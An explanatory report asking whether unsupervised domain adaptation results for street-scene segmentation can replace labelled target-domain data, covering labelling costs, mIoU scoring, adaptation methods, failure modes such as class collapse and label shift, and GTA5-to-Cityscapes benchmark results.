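# Whether unsupervised domain adaptation results can substitute for labelled target-domain data

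## What would adaptation results stand in for?

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a family of machine-learning methods for adapting a trained model to a new setting using only unlabelled data from that setting. A label is the right answer that a person attaches to an example, such as a box drawn around a pedestrian. The labelled training data comes from the source domain, and the new setting is the target domain. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a model that recognises animals in photographs and now has to recognise them in unlabelled drawings. Self-driving cars are among the main intended uses, since a car records street video far faster than anyone can label it.

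Suppose a company has trained a pedestrian detector on labelled images of German streets and now wants to use it in Boston. The company has plenty of Boston video but no labels for it. Germany is the source domain and Boston the target domain. Two such domains can differ in weather, lighting, textures, sensors and how often each class of object appears (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025, *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*). For example, Cityscapes, the standard research collection of labelled German street images, covers spring, summer and autumn in 50 cities, a few of them in neighbouring countries. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, who describe the dataset in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. If the company's images resemble Cityscapes, they include no pedestrians in heavy snow, which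 the detector would have to handle in a Boston winter.

The company could use the German detector in its Boston cars unchanged, as a source-only model. It could first adapt the detector by continuing to train it on Boston video, using the network's own guesses or statistical matching in place of the missing labels. Or it could pay people to label Boston images and train on those. A model of the same kind trained on target labels is the supervised reference (papers often call it the oracle model), and researchers treat it as a ceiling on what adaptation can reach. If adapted models came close to that ceiling in published tests, the company might well ask whether it needs Boston labels.

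Besides establishing accuracy, the company must state where and when the system will run before it drives: which districts, which types of road, what weather, day or night. Engineers call this statement the operational design domain (ODD). The company also needs an assurance case, or safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In their later account of the same method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress that such an argument holds only where its stated context holds. An assurance case written for Munich does not cover Boston, even if the software is identical.

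### Three jobs for a Boston label

If someone labelled Boston images, the company could use the labels for training, selection or verification, and "substitute" means something different in each case.

Supervised training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. A substitute for the labels is any other way to get an equally good network. If an adapted model makes as few errors in Boston as the supervised reference would, the company did not need the training labels, regardless of how the model works internally.

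Selection means choosing one model from dozens of candidates. The candidates include checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training, and networks trained with different settings, such as the learning rate or how confident a guess must be before the network trains on it. Developers with labelled Boston images pick the candidate that does best on them. A substitute for the labels has to put the candidates in roughly the right order, or at least rank a good one first, but it doesn't have to measure how good that candidate is.

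At verification, the company has one finished model and must find out how often it misses pedestrians in Boston, and whether it misses more of them at night or in the rain. A ranking can't answer this, so a substitute would have to give an error rate, with a realistic margin of error, for this model in this ODD. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector. It must reach a mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms) of at least 0.90 on stop signs, and it must hold that score across stated levels of rain, fog and glare. Checking this requires images in which the signs are marked. Paterson and colleagues also want people outside the development team to collect and keep the verification data, and they allow the model to be tested on those data only once the team thinks it is fit for release.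 The images in their example come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to find and remove German signs that do not apply.

European law also distinguishes these uses of data. Under the AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to tune its other parameters and its learning process, and testing data to independently evaluate its expected performance. The word "validation" can mislead, because in machine learning it usually refers to selection, while a safety engineer may take it to mean a check on the finished system.

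Researchers disagree about whether a company would ever have no target labels. Musgrave and colleagues assume that it has none. They argue that once a few labels exist, developers should train on them, which makes the problem semi-supervised adaptation. Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, find the assumption unrealistic. Few practitioners would be comfortable deploying a model that nobody had checked on labelled target data, and a company already paying for some labels could use a few for tuning or training. Englert and colleagues likewise assume that, given the money in autonomous driving, somebody can supply a small number of labels for practically any domain. This seems more realistic for a company about to put cars on public streets, and it means that how many labels the company has and how it uses them matter more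 than whether it has any.

### What a label costs

Labelling images by hand is slow. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimate that drawing a box around an object takes seven seconds. Assigning a class to every pixel in a street scene takes far longer. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues report an average of more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. They labelled 5,000 images this way, which took at least 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Rougher labels with loose outlines took under seven minutes per image. Even the careful labels are not perfectly repeatable, as two annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of the pixels.

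Labelling takes longer when conditions are bad. The annotators of *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset made for difficult conditions, needed 3 hours on average for the easiest images and 8 hours 40 minutes for the hardest. A second person spent close to half of that time checking for the first one's mistakes.

Automatic labelling, in which a large pretrained model proposes the labels, has cut these costs sharply. Griffin and colleagues, who work at Voxel51, a vendor of data tools, estimated that drawing boxes on the 70,000 training images of the driving dataset BDD would take people about 2,500 hours and cost about $46,000 through an annotation service. Their labelling model needed 19 minutes and 29 cents' worth of rented computing. Nobody checks the labels at that price, and quality fell more on BDD than on any of the three other datasets they tried. A small detector trained on the automatic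 labels reached an average precision of 0.43 at best for people, against 0.51 with human labels. For riders the figures were 0.04 and 0.31, and some versions of the labelling model marked no riders at all. Griffin and colleagues think better-worded class names would probably recover many of the missing labels.

Other studies keep some human labelling and report smaller savings. *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (Some and Namboodiri, 2025) used Meta's segmentation model SAM 2 to carry hand-drawn labels from one frame of a Cityscapes clip to other frames of the same clip. With 2,975 hand-labelled frames, the network scored 75.7 out of 100 on the standard measure (mIoU, defined below). With a third as many hand-labelled frames, and frames labelled by SAM 2 making up the difference, it scored 74.5. When only one frame in eleven was hand-labelled,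 the score fell to 66 or lower, which the paper attributes mostly to a lack of variety among the frames. For detecting objects in 3D, *MotionSync* (2026) reports that a quarter of the human labels, supplemented with automatic ones, recovered 96.9% of the accuracy of full human labelling on data from the robotaxi company Waymo.

Newer tools also do part of the checking. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) roughly doubled the output of their annotation pipeline for *SAM 3*, the successor to SAM 2, by having AI models judge the proposed outlines so that people could concentrate on correcting the failures. Crowds still cause many failures. In the busiest scene of *IndoorCrowd* (2026), a dataset of people filmed indoors, SAM 3 produced 3,596 detections where there were 2,128 people, and only 52% of the detections were right. In production, going by *DriveFoundry* (2026), models gradually take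 over the labelling while people inspect samples and review the difficult cases.

Most of this saving is on training data. In *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026) advise research groups to ask whether they lack training data or a trustworthy way to measure performance. Large automatically labelled collections help with a shortage of training data. For measurement, they recommend smaller sets with the best annotation available, and their own evaluation data has labels that people drew or verified. The BDD figures suggest why. An automatic label is another model's prediction, so a test against automatic labels measures how closely two models agree. If the company tested its detector against labels that contained no riders, a detector that could not detect riders would not score any lower for missing them.

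### How the benchmarks keep score

Much of the driving research on UDA concerns semantic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a class such as road, car or person. Pixel labels cost the most, so the wish to avoid them is strongest there. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, one computes

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly gave to the class, FP the number it gave to the class wrongly, and FN the number that belong to the class but went elsewhere. The mIoU is the average over all classes. In Cityscapes there are 19 of them, and the counts run over the whole test set.

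For example, a test set might have 1,000 pixels, 900 of them road and 100 pedestrian. The model labels 60 of the pedestrian pixels correctly and the other 40 as road. It also labels 20 road pixels as pedestrian. The IoU for pedestrians is 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 0.50, and for road it is 880 / (880 + 40 + 20) ≈ 0.94. The mIoU is therefore about 0.72, or 72 on the 0–100 scale that most papers use, even though the model labelled 94% of all pixels correctly.

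In that example, mIoU works as its designers intended, by keeping a large, easy class from hiding poor results on a small, hard one. This protection is weaker with 19 classes. If the pedestrian IoU fell from 50 to 0 and nothing else changed, mIoU would drop by only 2.6 points. The score is also based on pixels, not on the number of pedestrians found. Suppose one pedestrian close to the car fills 9,900 pixels and another, far off, fills 100. A model that outlines the near one perfectly and misses the far one has a pedestrian IoU of 99, despite missing half the pedestrians. Cordts and colleagues recognised this bias towards large objects and proposed a second score that weights pixels by the size of the object they belong to.

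A typical UDA paper compares the mIoU of the source-only model, the adapted model and the supervised reference. For example, if the scores were 60, 72 and 80, adaptation would have closed 12 points of a 20-point gap. In the usual benchmark, the source domain is GTA5, a set of labelled frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and the target domain is Cityscapes. In the protocol that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers adapt the model on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images without their labels, then score it on the 500 labelled validation images. (Cityscapes also has 1,525 test images, whose labels are private.) Each city appears in only one of these sets, so the scored images show different cities from the ones used in adaptation, though the same project recorded them all in the same three seasons. Evaluation is looser in image classification, where, according to Musgrave and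 colleagues, papers usually report accuracy on the same target images used to adapt the model.

"Unsupervised" therefore describes only the training. The scoring uses target labels, and some studies also used them to choose settings. The company can train on its Boston video in the same way, but it has no Boston labels to score the result. It could cite a published score from another pair of domains, but it would then have to argue that a method that worked from a video game to German streets will work about as well from German streets to Boston.

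## How does a network adapt without target labels, and when does it fail?

Whether a method that worked on one pair of domains will work on another depends partly on how it uses the unlabelled images. Most methods use either adversarial alignment or self-training. Adversarial alignment trains the network to compute similar internal features for source and target images. In self-training, the network labels the target images itself and then trains on those labels. Both rely on assumptions about the target domain that unlabelled images cannot confirm. When these assumptions are wrong, the adapted network can perform worse than the source-only model, which researchers call negative transfer.

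### Adversarial alignment

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) described the best-known method of this kind, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It has three parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. A label predictor turns the features into a class, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A domain classifier uses the same features to estimate whether the image came from the source or the target domain. The domain classifier needs no human labels, because the company already knows which images came from Germany and which from Boston.

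The three parts share one training objective:

E = L_label − λ (L_domain,source + L_domain,target)

A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. L_label is the average classification loss on the labelled source images, and the terms in brackets are the domain classifier's average losses on source and target images. Training adjusts the domain classifier to raise E, which makes it better at telling the domains apart, and adjusts the label predictor and feature extractor to lower E. The label predictor therefore gets better at classifying source images, while the feature extractor moves towards features that help the label predictor but not the domain classifier. The constant λ sets the balance between these aims.

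Networks learn by passing a gradient backwards from the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. Ganin and colleagues add a single "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so training improves the domain classifier while pushing the feature extractor towards features that make the domains harder to classify.

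The effect is visible in a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target points form the same crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the source points correctly but got some of the target points wrong, whereas the DANN classified every point in both sets correctly.

If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the label predictor receives much the same mix of features from Boston as from Germany. The method is meant to give Boston pedestrians the features of German pedestrians, but the objective doesn't require this, because its domain terms compare the two sets of features as wholes and ignore the classes within them.

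### Self-training with a teacher

For street scenes, self-training has largely replaced adversarial alignment. *DAFormer* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) uses self-training because adversarial training was less stable and, by then, less accurate. The method uses two copies of the network, a student that learns in the usual way and a teacher that labels the target images.

Suppose the next Boston frame shows a road, a sidewalk and a cyclist. For every pixel, the teacher computes a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the pixel's pseudo-label. A pixel in the middle of the road might get 0.99 for road. A pixel on the sidewalk might get 0.60 for road and 0.40 for sidewalk, so it would be wrongly labelled as road.

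The method then estimates how reliable the frame's pseudo-labels are, by counting the pixels whose highest probability exceeds a threshold τ, commonly 0.968:

q = (pixels with highest probability above τ) / (all pixels)

If 70% of the pixels pass, q is 0.7. DAFormer multiplies the loss for the whole frame by q, so the doubtful sidewalk pixel counts as much as the road pixel. Other methods discard every pixel below the threshold. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026) start from such a method in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, but point out that it teaches the student only from the parts of the target domain that were already easy.

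Next the student trains on an altered copy of the frame, with shifted colours, some blur, and pieces of a labelled source image pasted in. The update moves its output closer to the pseudo-labels and, for the pasted pieces, to their true labels. The student also trains on ordinary source images throughout. Last, the teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

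With the common setting of α = 0.999, each step moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way toward the student's. The teacher is in effect an average over roughly the last thousand versions of the student, so one bad update hardly changes it. The loop then repeats with another frame.

A network can improve by training on its own output because the teacher labels a clean image and the student has to reproduce those labels from a degraded version. If most pseudo-labels are right, the student learns to recognise Boston roads under many more conditions, and the teacher slowly improves as a result. If many are wrong, the same process spreads the errors.

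### The loss in current segmentation methods

Englert and colleagues write the loss used by the leading segmentation methods as a sum of four terms:

L = L_S + q λ_T L_T + q λ_M L_M + λ_FD L_FD

L_S is the loss on source images with their true labels, and L_T is the pseudo-label loss described above. Each λ is the constant weight on its term.

L_M comes from masked image consistency, which Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *MIC* to separate classes that look alike up close, such as road and sidewalk, or pedestrian and rider. The method divides a target image into 64-by-64-pixel squares and blanks out about 70% of them at random. The student labels the whole image, blanks included, and the loss compares its predictions with the teacher's pseudo-labels for the unmasked image. To get a low loss, the student has to use the surroundings. A kerb, for instance, is a clue that the grey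 surface behind it is sidewalk. Across seven combinations of network and adaptation method on the GTA5-to-Cityscapes benchmark, the term raised mIoU by 1.2 to 4.7 points, and sidewalk and rider were among the classes that gained most. But the training labels still come from the teacher, so if it labels an entire sidewalk as road, masking trains the student to do the same from context.

The feature-distance term, L_FD, keeps the network from losing what it learned before adaptation. Segmentation networks usually start from a model pretrained on a large, general image collection, which for DAFormer was ImageNet. Hoyer and colleagues noticed that their network could segment some classes early in training but lost the ability within a few hundred steps. They suspected that training on game images was corrupting the general features learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty for moving away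 from those features. They applied it only to objects with a definite shape, such as buses, because ImageNet consists mostly of such objects. Locating these objects requires labels, so they could apply the penalty only to source images.

In *VFM-UDA++*, Englert and Dubbelman (2025) found that this version lowered mIoU by 4.1 points when they started from a vision foundation model, a large image model pretrained on much broader data. Their replacement, a penalty that covers the whole image, needs no labels and works in both domains, raised mIoU by 1.0 point, or by 0.3 when they trained on much more data. Of the terms that use target images, it is the only one that doesn't depend on pseudo-labels. It can preserve a useful distinction between riders and pedestrians if the pretrained model already makes one, but it provides no information about which pixels are riders.

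### Errors that reinforce themselves

In *DACS*, Tranheden, Olsson and colleagues (2020) proposed pasting pieces of source images into target images, after seeing the results of adapting without this step. They adapted a network from GTA5 to Cityscapes in several ways. The scores are low by current standards, but their pattern explains why later methods have so many safeguards.

| IoU on Cityscapes | Source-only | Pseudo-labels alone | Pasting between target images | Pasting from source images (DACS) |
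|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 63.3 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 89.9 |
| Sidewalk | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Person | 51.0 | 4.9 | 56.1 | 67.2 |
| Rider | 17.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Bicycle | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Train | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all 19 classes | 32.9 | 23.0 | 35.1 | 52.1 |

With pseudo-labels alone, the network got better at recognizing roads but almost stopped recognizing people, and eight of the 19 classes fell below 1. Training this way tends to replace rare classes with common ones that resemble them. For example, the teacher labels the sidewalk pixel in the Boston frame as road, and training on that label makes "road" more probable for similar pixels. More of them then pass the confidence threshold as road, so the next round of pseudo-labels contains even less sidewalk.

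Tranheden and colleagues explain the merging through entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Training on pseudo-labels lowers entropy, and one way the network can lower it is to stop distinguishing between two similar classes. Confidence can therefore rise while the network gets worse, so it would be a poor way for the company to check progress.

The result of pasting between target images is in some ways more worrying than the outright collapse. The mean score was 2.2 points above the source-only model's, so adaptation helped by the usual measure. But the network no longer recognised sidewalks, riders or bicycles at all, and it labelled riders as pedestrians, who move quite differently in traffic.

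Pasting from source images mostly solved the problem. The method cuts half of the classes out of a labelled source image and pastes them into the target image, so correctly labelled riders and sidewalks keep appearing next to pixels from Boston. The mean score rose by 19 points, but the score for trains fell from 3.5 to zero.

Hoyer and colleagues found that when a class was rare in the source data, whether their DAFormer network learned it depended on the random order of the training images. In some runs the network learned the class late, and in others it never did. They therefore showed the network images with rare classes more often. If f_c is the share of source pixels that belong to class c, their method picks a class with probability proportional to exp((1 − f_c)/T), where a smaller T favours rare classes more strongly, and then picks a source image that contains it. With this and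 their other changes, the IoU for trains rose to 65, from 16 in earlier work. The method uses only source labels, so the company could apply it. But if the network still failed to learn a class in one training run out of five, the company would need some labelled Boston images, or at least a person looking at the output, to notice.

Newer methods are designed to produce better pseudo-labels in the first place. Cheon and colleagues use SAM, the predecessor of SAM 2, to outline objects without naming them. If all the pixels that the network labels with high confidence inside an outline have the same pseudo-label, the whole outline gets that label. This brings more of each image into training, and with the paper's other changes it added 1.3 points of mIoU to a strong baseline. But if the high-confidence pixels share the wrong label, the error spreads to the entire object.

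### Classes that the source lacks

A network cannot adapt to a class that has no labelled examples in the source domain. The teacher can only predict classes it has learned, and its predictions become the pseudo-labels.

One example in the benchmarks is SYNTHIA, another synthetic dataset of street scenes, which has labels for only 16 of the 19 Cityscapes classes and lacks terrain, truck and train. A network adapted from SYNTHIA to Cityscapes must still give some label to the pixels of a truck, perhaps bus or car. If it does so with high confidence, self-training strengthens the mistake. Researchers leave the three classes out of the average, and some leave out three more. This is sensible for comparing methods, but the published mIoU then does not measure how well the network recognises trucks, which is essential for a car that will meet them.

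### Label shift

A class that appears in both domains can still cause trouble if it is more common in one of them. This difference in class frequencies, called label shift, is a particular problem for adversarial alignment, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). The clearest version of the argument is in a companion paper, Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). It compares groups of people instead of domains, but the same mathematics applies.

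Suppose 50% of the German images contain a pedestrian but only 10% of the Boston images do. Suppose also that alignment has worked perfectly, so the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. Because the label predictor uses only the features, it must predict "pedestrian" for the same share of images, r, in both domains.

In Germany, the true share is 50%. If the network answers "pedestrian" for r of the images, its error rate is at least the gap between r and 50%, however well it chooses the images. In Boston, its error rate is at least the gap between r and 10%. Adding the two gives

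error in Germany + error in Boston ≥ |50% − r| + |r − 10%| ≥ 40%

whatever the value of r. The errors in the two domains must add up to at least 40 percentage points.

Training also pushes the source error towards zero, which pushes r towards 50%. The errors then all occur in Boston, where the network predicts a pedestrian in half of the images although only a tenth contain one, so at least 40 of every 100 predictions are false alarms. A network without aligned features could in principle classify every image in both cities correctly, but alignment makes this impossible.

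Real alignment is never perfect, and the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove allows for that. Its bound is looser, with a minimum of only about 7 points for the same frequencies under perfect alignment, but it shows that the minimum rises as the features become more alike. They saw a similar effect when they trained DANNs to recognise digits across three datasets with different digit frequencies. In all four pairings they tried, accuracy in the target domain rose sharply within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer without target labels would have seen only the rising source accuracy and had no reason to stop training.

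*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, a 2020 paper that builds on this theorem, calls the combination of aligned features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019), Wu, Kaushik and colleagues replace exact alignment with a weaker condition and state the assumptions under which it works.

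The theorem covers only alignment, but label shift also hurts self-training. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 adaptation methods from several families on 560 pairs of source and target data, with tasks ranging from satellite images to tumour detection. Because the standard datasets have little label shift, it varied the class frequencies in the target data artificially. The popular methods often beat the source-only model without added shift, but often fell below it when the shift was severe. All the tasks were classification, so the size of the effect may differ for street scenes. Even so, results on a benchmark where class frequencies hardly change are weak evidence of how a method will perform in a city where they do change.

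Garg and colleagues also offer a remedy, which often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts and changed it little otherwise. It balances the classes during training, using pseudo-labels for the target images, and then adjusts the network's output to an estimate of the target frequencies. Suppose a network trained on balanced data gives an image a 60% chance of containing a pedestrian, and the estimated pedestrian rate in Boston is 10%. The correction multiplies 0.6 by 0.1 and 0.4 by 0.9, then rescales the results to add up to one, which leaves a 14% chance. If the estimate is right, this makes the answers more accurate on average. But the estimate comes from the network's predictions on unlabelled images, and if it is too low, the network will miss pedestrians it would otherwise have reported. A car company also should not rely on accuracy alone, because accuracy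 treats a missed pedestrian and a false alarm as equally bad.

Knowing the true class frequencies would help a great deal. In one experiment, Tranheden and colleagues took the version that pasted only between target images and steered its predictions towards the real class frequencies of Cityscapes. The mIoU rose from 35.1 to 48.0, and the network predicted sidewalks, riders and bicycles again. The researchers did not count this as a legitimate method, since the frequencies came from target labels.

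### What unlabelled data can reveal

The company could use unlabelled images to measure how the inputs differ. It would train a classifier to tell German images from Boston images, then measure the classifier's error rate ε on images held out from training. Ganin and colleagues use a standard distance based on this error, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. Computing the distance separately for night, rain and snow would show in which of these conditions the Boston images differ most from the German ones.

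The distance between two domains does not show whether the correct label for a given input differs between them. In Germany, yellow lines on a road are temporary markings for roadworks, while in Boston they separate opposing traffic. A domain classifier would soon learn that yellow lines are more common in Boston, but its output would not show what the lines mean.

Zhao and colleagues constructed a small example in which alignment fails completely. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" for the upper half. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" for the lower half. A single rule, "yes" between −½ and 1½, is correct for both. If a feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so they are perfectly aligned. But "yes" is still the upper half for the source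 and the lower half for the target, so a predictor that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target. The class frequencies are 50% in both domains, so label shift does not cause the failure, and every quantity that a developer could compute without target labels would look ideal.

Without assumptions, no method can ensure that a network adapts correctly to unlabelled images. Two cities could supply identical images that have different correct labels, and any method would produce the same network for both. For the same reason, unlabelled images alone cannot establish a network's accuracy. Researchers therefore assume that something stays fixed across domains, commonly that each class looks the same and only the class frequencies change. Garg and colleagues point out that such assumptions usually fail to some degree. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, the share of positive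 tests changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself.

The assumption that class meanings stay fixed is reasonable for most street classes, since a pedestrian in Boston is still a pedestrian. This is probably a large part of why adaptation works as often as it does. The assumption is less safe where the correct label depends on local rules, as with road markings, or on annotators' habits. Englert and Dubbelman show one Cityscapes image in which the labels trace the separate bars of a fence and another in which they fill the whole fence. No amount of unlabelled video would show which of the two a network should produce.

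## How close does adaptation from synthetic images come to training on real labels?

Much of the research on adaptation for street scenes starts from synthetic images because the software that draws them can also label every pixel at almost no cost. If adaptation from these images matched training on real labels, the company would not need any hand-labelled training images from Boston or Germany.

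The two standard benchmarks, GTA5→Cityscapes and SYNTHIA→Cityscapes, have the same target domain but different source images. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation*, report that GTA5 has 24,966 labelled frames, seen from a car driving through American-style virtual cities, and use 9,400 images from SYNTHIA. Scores for both benchmarks come from the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which some researchers have also used to tune their settings.

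### The GTA5 record

In 2018 AdaptSegNet, an adversarial alignment method, scored 42.4 mIoU on GTA5→Cityscapes, according to a table of past results in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026). DAFormer reached 68.3 in 2021 by combining self-training with a transformer, a newer type of network. The same group raised the score to 73.8 with HRDA (2022), which makes better use of high-resolution detail, and then to 75.9 with MIC, which uses masking. VFM-UDA++ (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) reached 79.8.

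Both the adaptation methods and the networks improved over these years. Comparing each adapted score with that of a similar network trained only on the GTA5 images can separate the two effects. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives such figures for its own method and two of the older ones.

| Method | Year | GTA5 images only | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptSegNet | 2018 | 37.1 | 42.4 | 5.3 |
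| DAFormer | 2021 | 52.3 | 68.3 | 16.0 |
| HRDA | 2022 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 16.4 |
| Rein++ | 2025 | 71.9 | 78.2 | 6.3 |
| VFM-UDA++ | 2025 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |

Adaptation added about 16 points in 2021 and 2022 but only 6 to 8 in 2025. The score without adaptation rose so much over that period that a 2025 network trained without target images beats DAFormer after adaptation.

Most of that rise probably comes from pretraining. Both 2025 methods start from vision foundation models. VFM-UDA++ uses DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels on a large, curated image collection. When Englert and Dubbelman kept the adaptation method fixed and changed only the pretrained network, the score rose from 72.5 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining to 79.1 with DINOv2.

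Two methods from 2026 score lower on this benchmark, though both use older networks. Cheon and colleagues reach 77.4 with a network about a quarter the size of the one in VFM-UDA++, and Fan and colleagues reach 54.4 with the type of network that AdaptSegNet used. Differences of about a point deserve little weight, because when Cheon and colleagues reran DAFormer, HRDA and MIC, the scores were 0.1 to 1.6 points below the published ones.

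Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, take on a harder target, adapting a network from Cityscapes to images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their method finds patches that the network classifies with low confidence, covers them with easily recognised patches of the same class, such as sidewalk, and trains the network to give the same answer for both versions of the image. They score 75.7, 1.9 points above the previous best, but still find a noticeable gap between adaptation and full supervision. Snow-covered sidewalks are a typical failure of earlier methods, and starting from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, does not remove the problem.

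### The case that the gap has nearly closed

The supervised reference for VFM-UDA++ scores 85.0, which is 13.2 points above the source-only model. Adaptation from GTA5 alone gains 8.0 of those points, or about 61% of the gap.

More data narrows the gap further. Englert and Dubbelman also trained a model on about 59,000 labelled images from GTA5, SYNTHIA and a third synthetic dataset, SynScapes, and adapted it to about 41,000 unlabelled images from five real driving datasets, including Cityscapes. It scored 82.2, within 2.8 points of the supervised reference, without training on any human-labelled real images.

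Even 2.8 points may overstate the difference, because the Cityscapes labels contain mistakes. The adapted model found a person, a traffic sign and a pole that the annotators had left out, and it recognised a motorcycle that they had labelled as a bicycle. The scoring counts all of these as errors. The supervised reference is scored the same way, but it trained on labels from the same project, so it could learn the annotators' habits.

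To see how much differences in labelling rules might matter, Englert and Dubbelman trained the network on labels from the other real datasets, leaving out Cityscapes. They reason that if every dataset followed the same rules, this model should do about as well as the supervised reference. It scored 83.0, two points lower, and they attribute the gap partly to inconsistent annotation. The adapted model is only 0.8 points behind this model trained on other datasets' real labels.

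The argument is plausible, but we can't tell from the experiment how large the effect is. The other datasets differ from Cityscapes in their places, cameras and weather as well as their labelling, so the two points reflect both labelling differences and ordinary domain shift. The comparison also favours the adapted model, which had trained on unlabelled Cityscapes images, while the other model had never seen the target domain. If part of the gap does come from annotators' habits, such as whether they labelled the holes in a fence as fence, closing that part would do little to make a car safer.

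The fully supervised score depends on the model. Englert and Dubbelman cite a supervised model with 912 million parameters, nearly three times as many as theirs, that scores 86.0. In *What Makes Synthetic Data Effective in Image Segmentation* (2026), a DINOv3 network of about the same size as theirs scored 82.6 with the real Cityscapes labels and 83.3 with synthetic images added. The best adapted score is therefore from less than half a point to almost four points below full supervision, depending on the comparison. On this benchmark, at least, using adaptation in place of training labels would reduce average accuracy only a little.

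### How much does adaptation itself contribute?

A network that scores well after adaptation might have scored just as well without it. Englert and colleagues tested this by training the VFM-UDA++ network on several collections of labelled source images, each with and without adaptation to unlabelled Cityscapes images. They argue that a real company has much more varied labelled data than GTA5, so they enlarged the source data in steps, first with synthetic images and then with real ones.

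Every model was also scored on WildDash2, a dataset of varied and difficult road scenes that none of them had trained on. This tested whether a network that adapts to one narrow target loses accuracy on scenes from other places.

| Labelled source data | Cityscapes: source-only | Cityscapes: adapted | Gain | WildDash2: source-only | WildDash2: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
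| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| BDD (real) | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| BDD, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC (real) | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 | 73.9 | 74.7 |

With GTA5 alone, adaptation improved the network by 8 points. With SYNTHIA and the photorealistic UrbanSyn dataset added, the gain fell to less than 2 points, because the source-only model had already improved by 7.9. Adding about 17,000 synthetic images, which need no manual labelling, therefore improved the network about as much as adapting it to real images.

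Wei and colleagues found a similar result with different foundation models. Their best model trained on these three synthetic datasets scored 79.0 without any target images, slightly higher than the 78.2 of their best model adapted from GTA5.

Adaptation had even less to add when the source data was real. A network trained on labelled images from Mapillary Vistas (a large collection of street-level photographs), ACDC (which covers fog, night, rain and snow) and BDD scored 83.0 on Cityscapes without adaptation. Adapting it to Cityscapes changed the score by −0.3, which is too small to count as harm but is not an improvement. Englert and Dubbelman had earlier reported the same score of 83.0 for their model trained on other real datasets, and had presented it as a more realistic upper bound for adaptation. For the company, that upper bound is a source-only model it could simply buy or build.

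Adding more unlabelled images did not restore the advantage. More Cityscapes images lowered the adapted score by 0.3 points with GTA5 as the source and left it unchanged with the larger synthetic collection. Adding images from four other real datasets changed the score by −0.2 to +1.4 points, depending on the source data. If this holds elsewhere, the company's hours of additional Boston video would be less useful than one might expect from the amount of footage.

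The result most favourable to adaptation came from replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes in the synthetic training data. The source-only model's score fell from 79.7 to 75.9, while the adapted model's fell by only 0.7 points. Englert and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled target images help guide training when the source data are less suitable.

A company without target labels couldn't measure which synthetic dataset suited Boston better. Adaptation could therefore be valuable, because it would limit the harm from a poor choice, but the company still wouldn't know whether it had made one.

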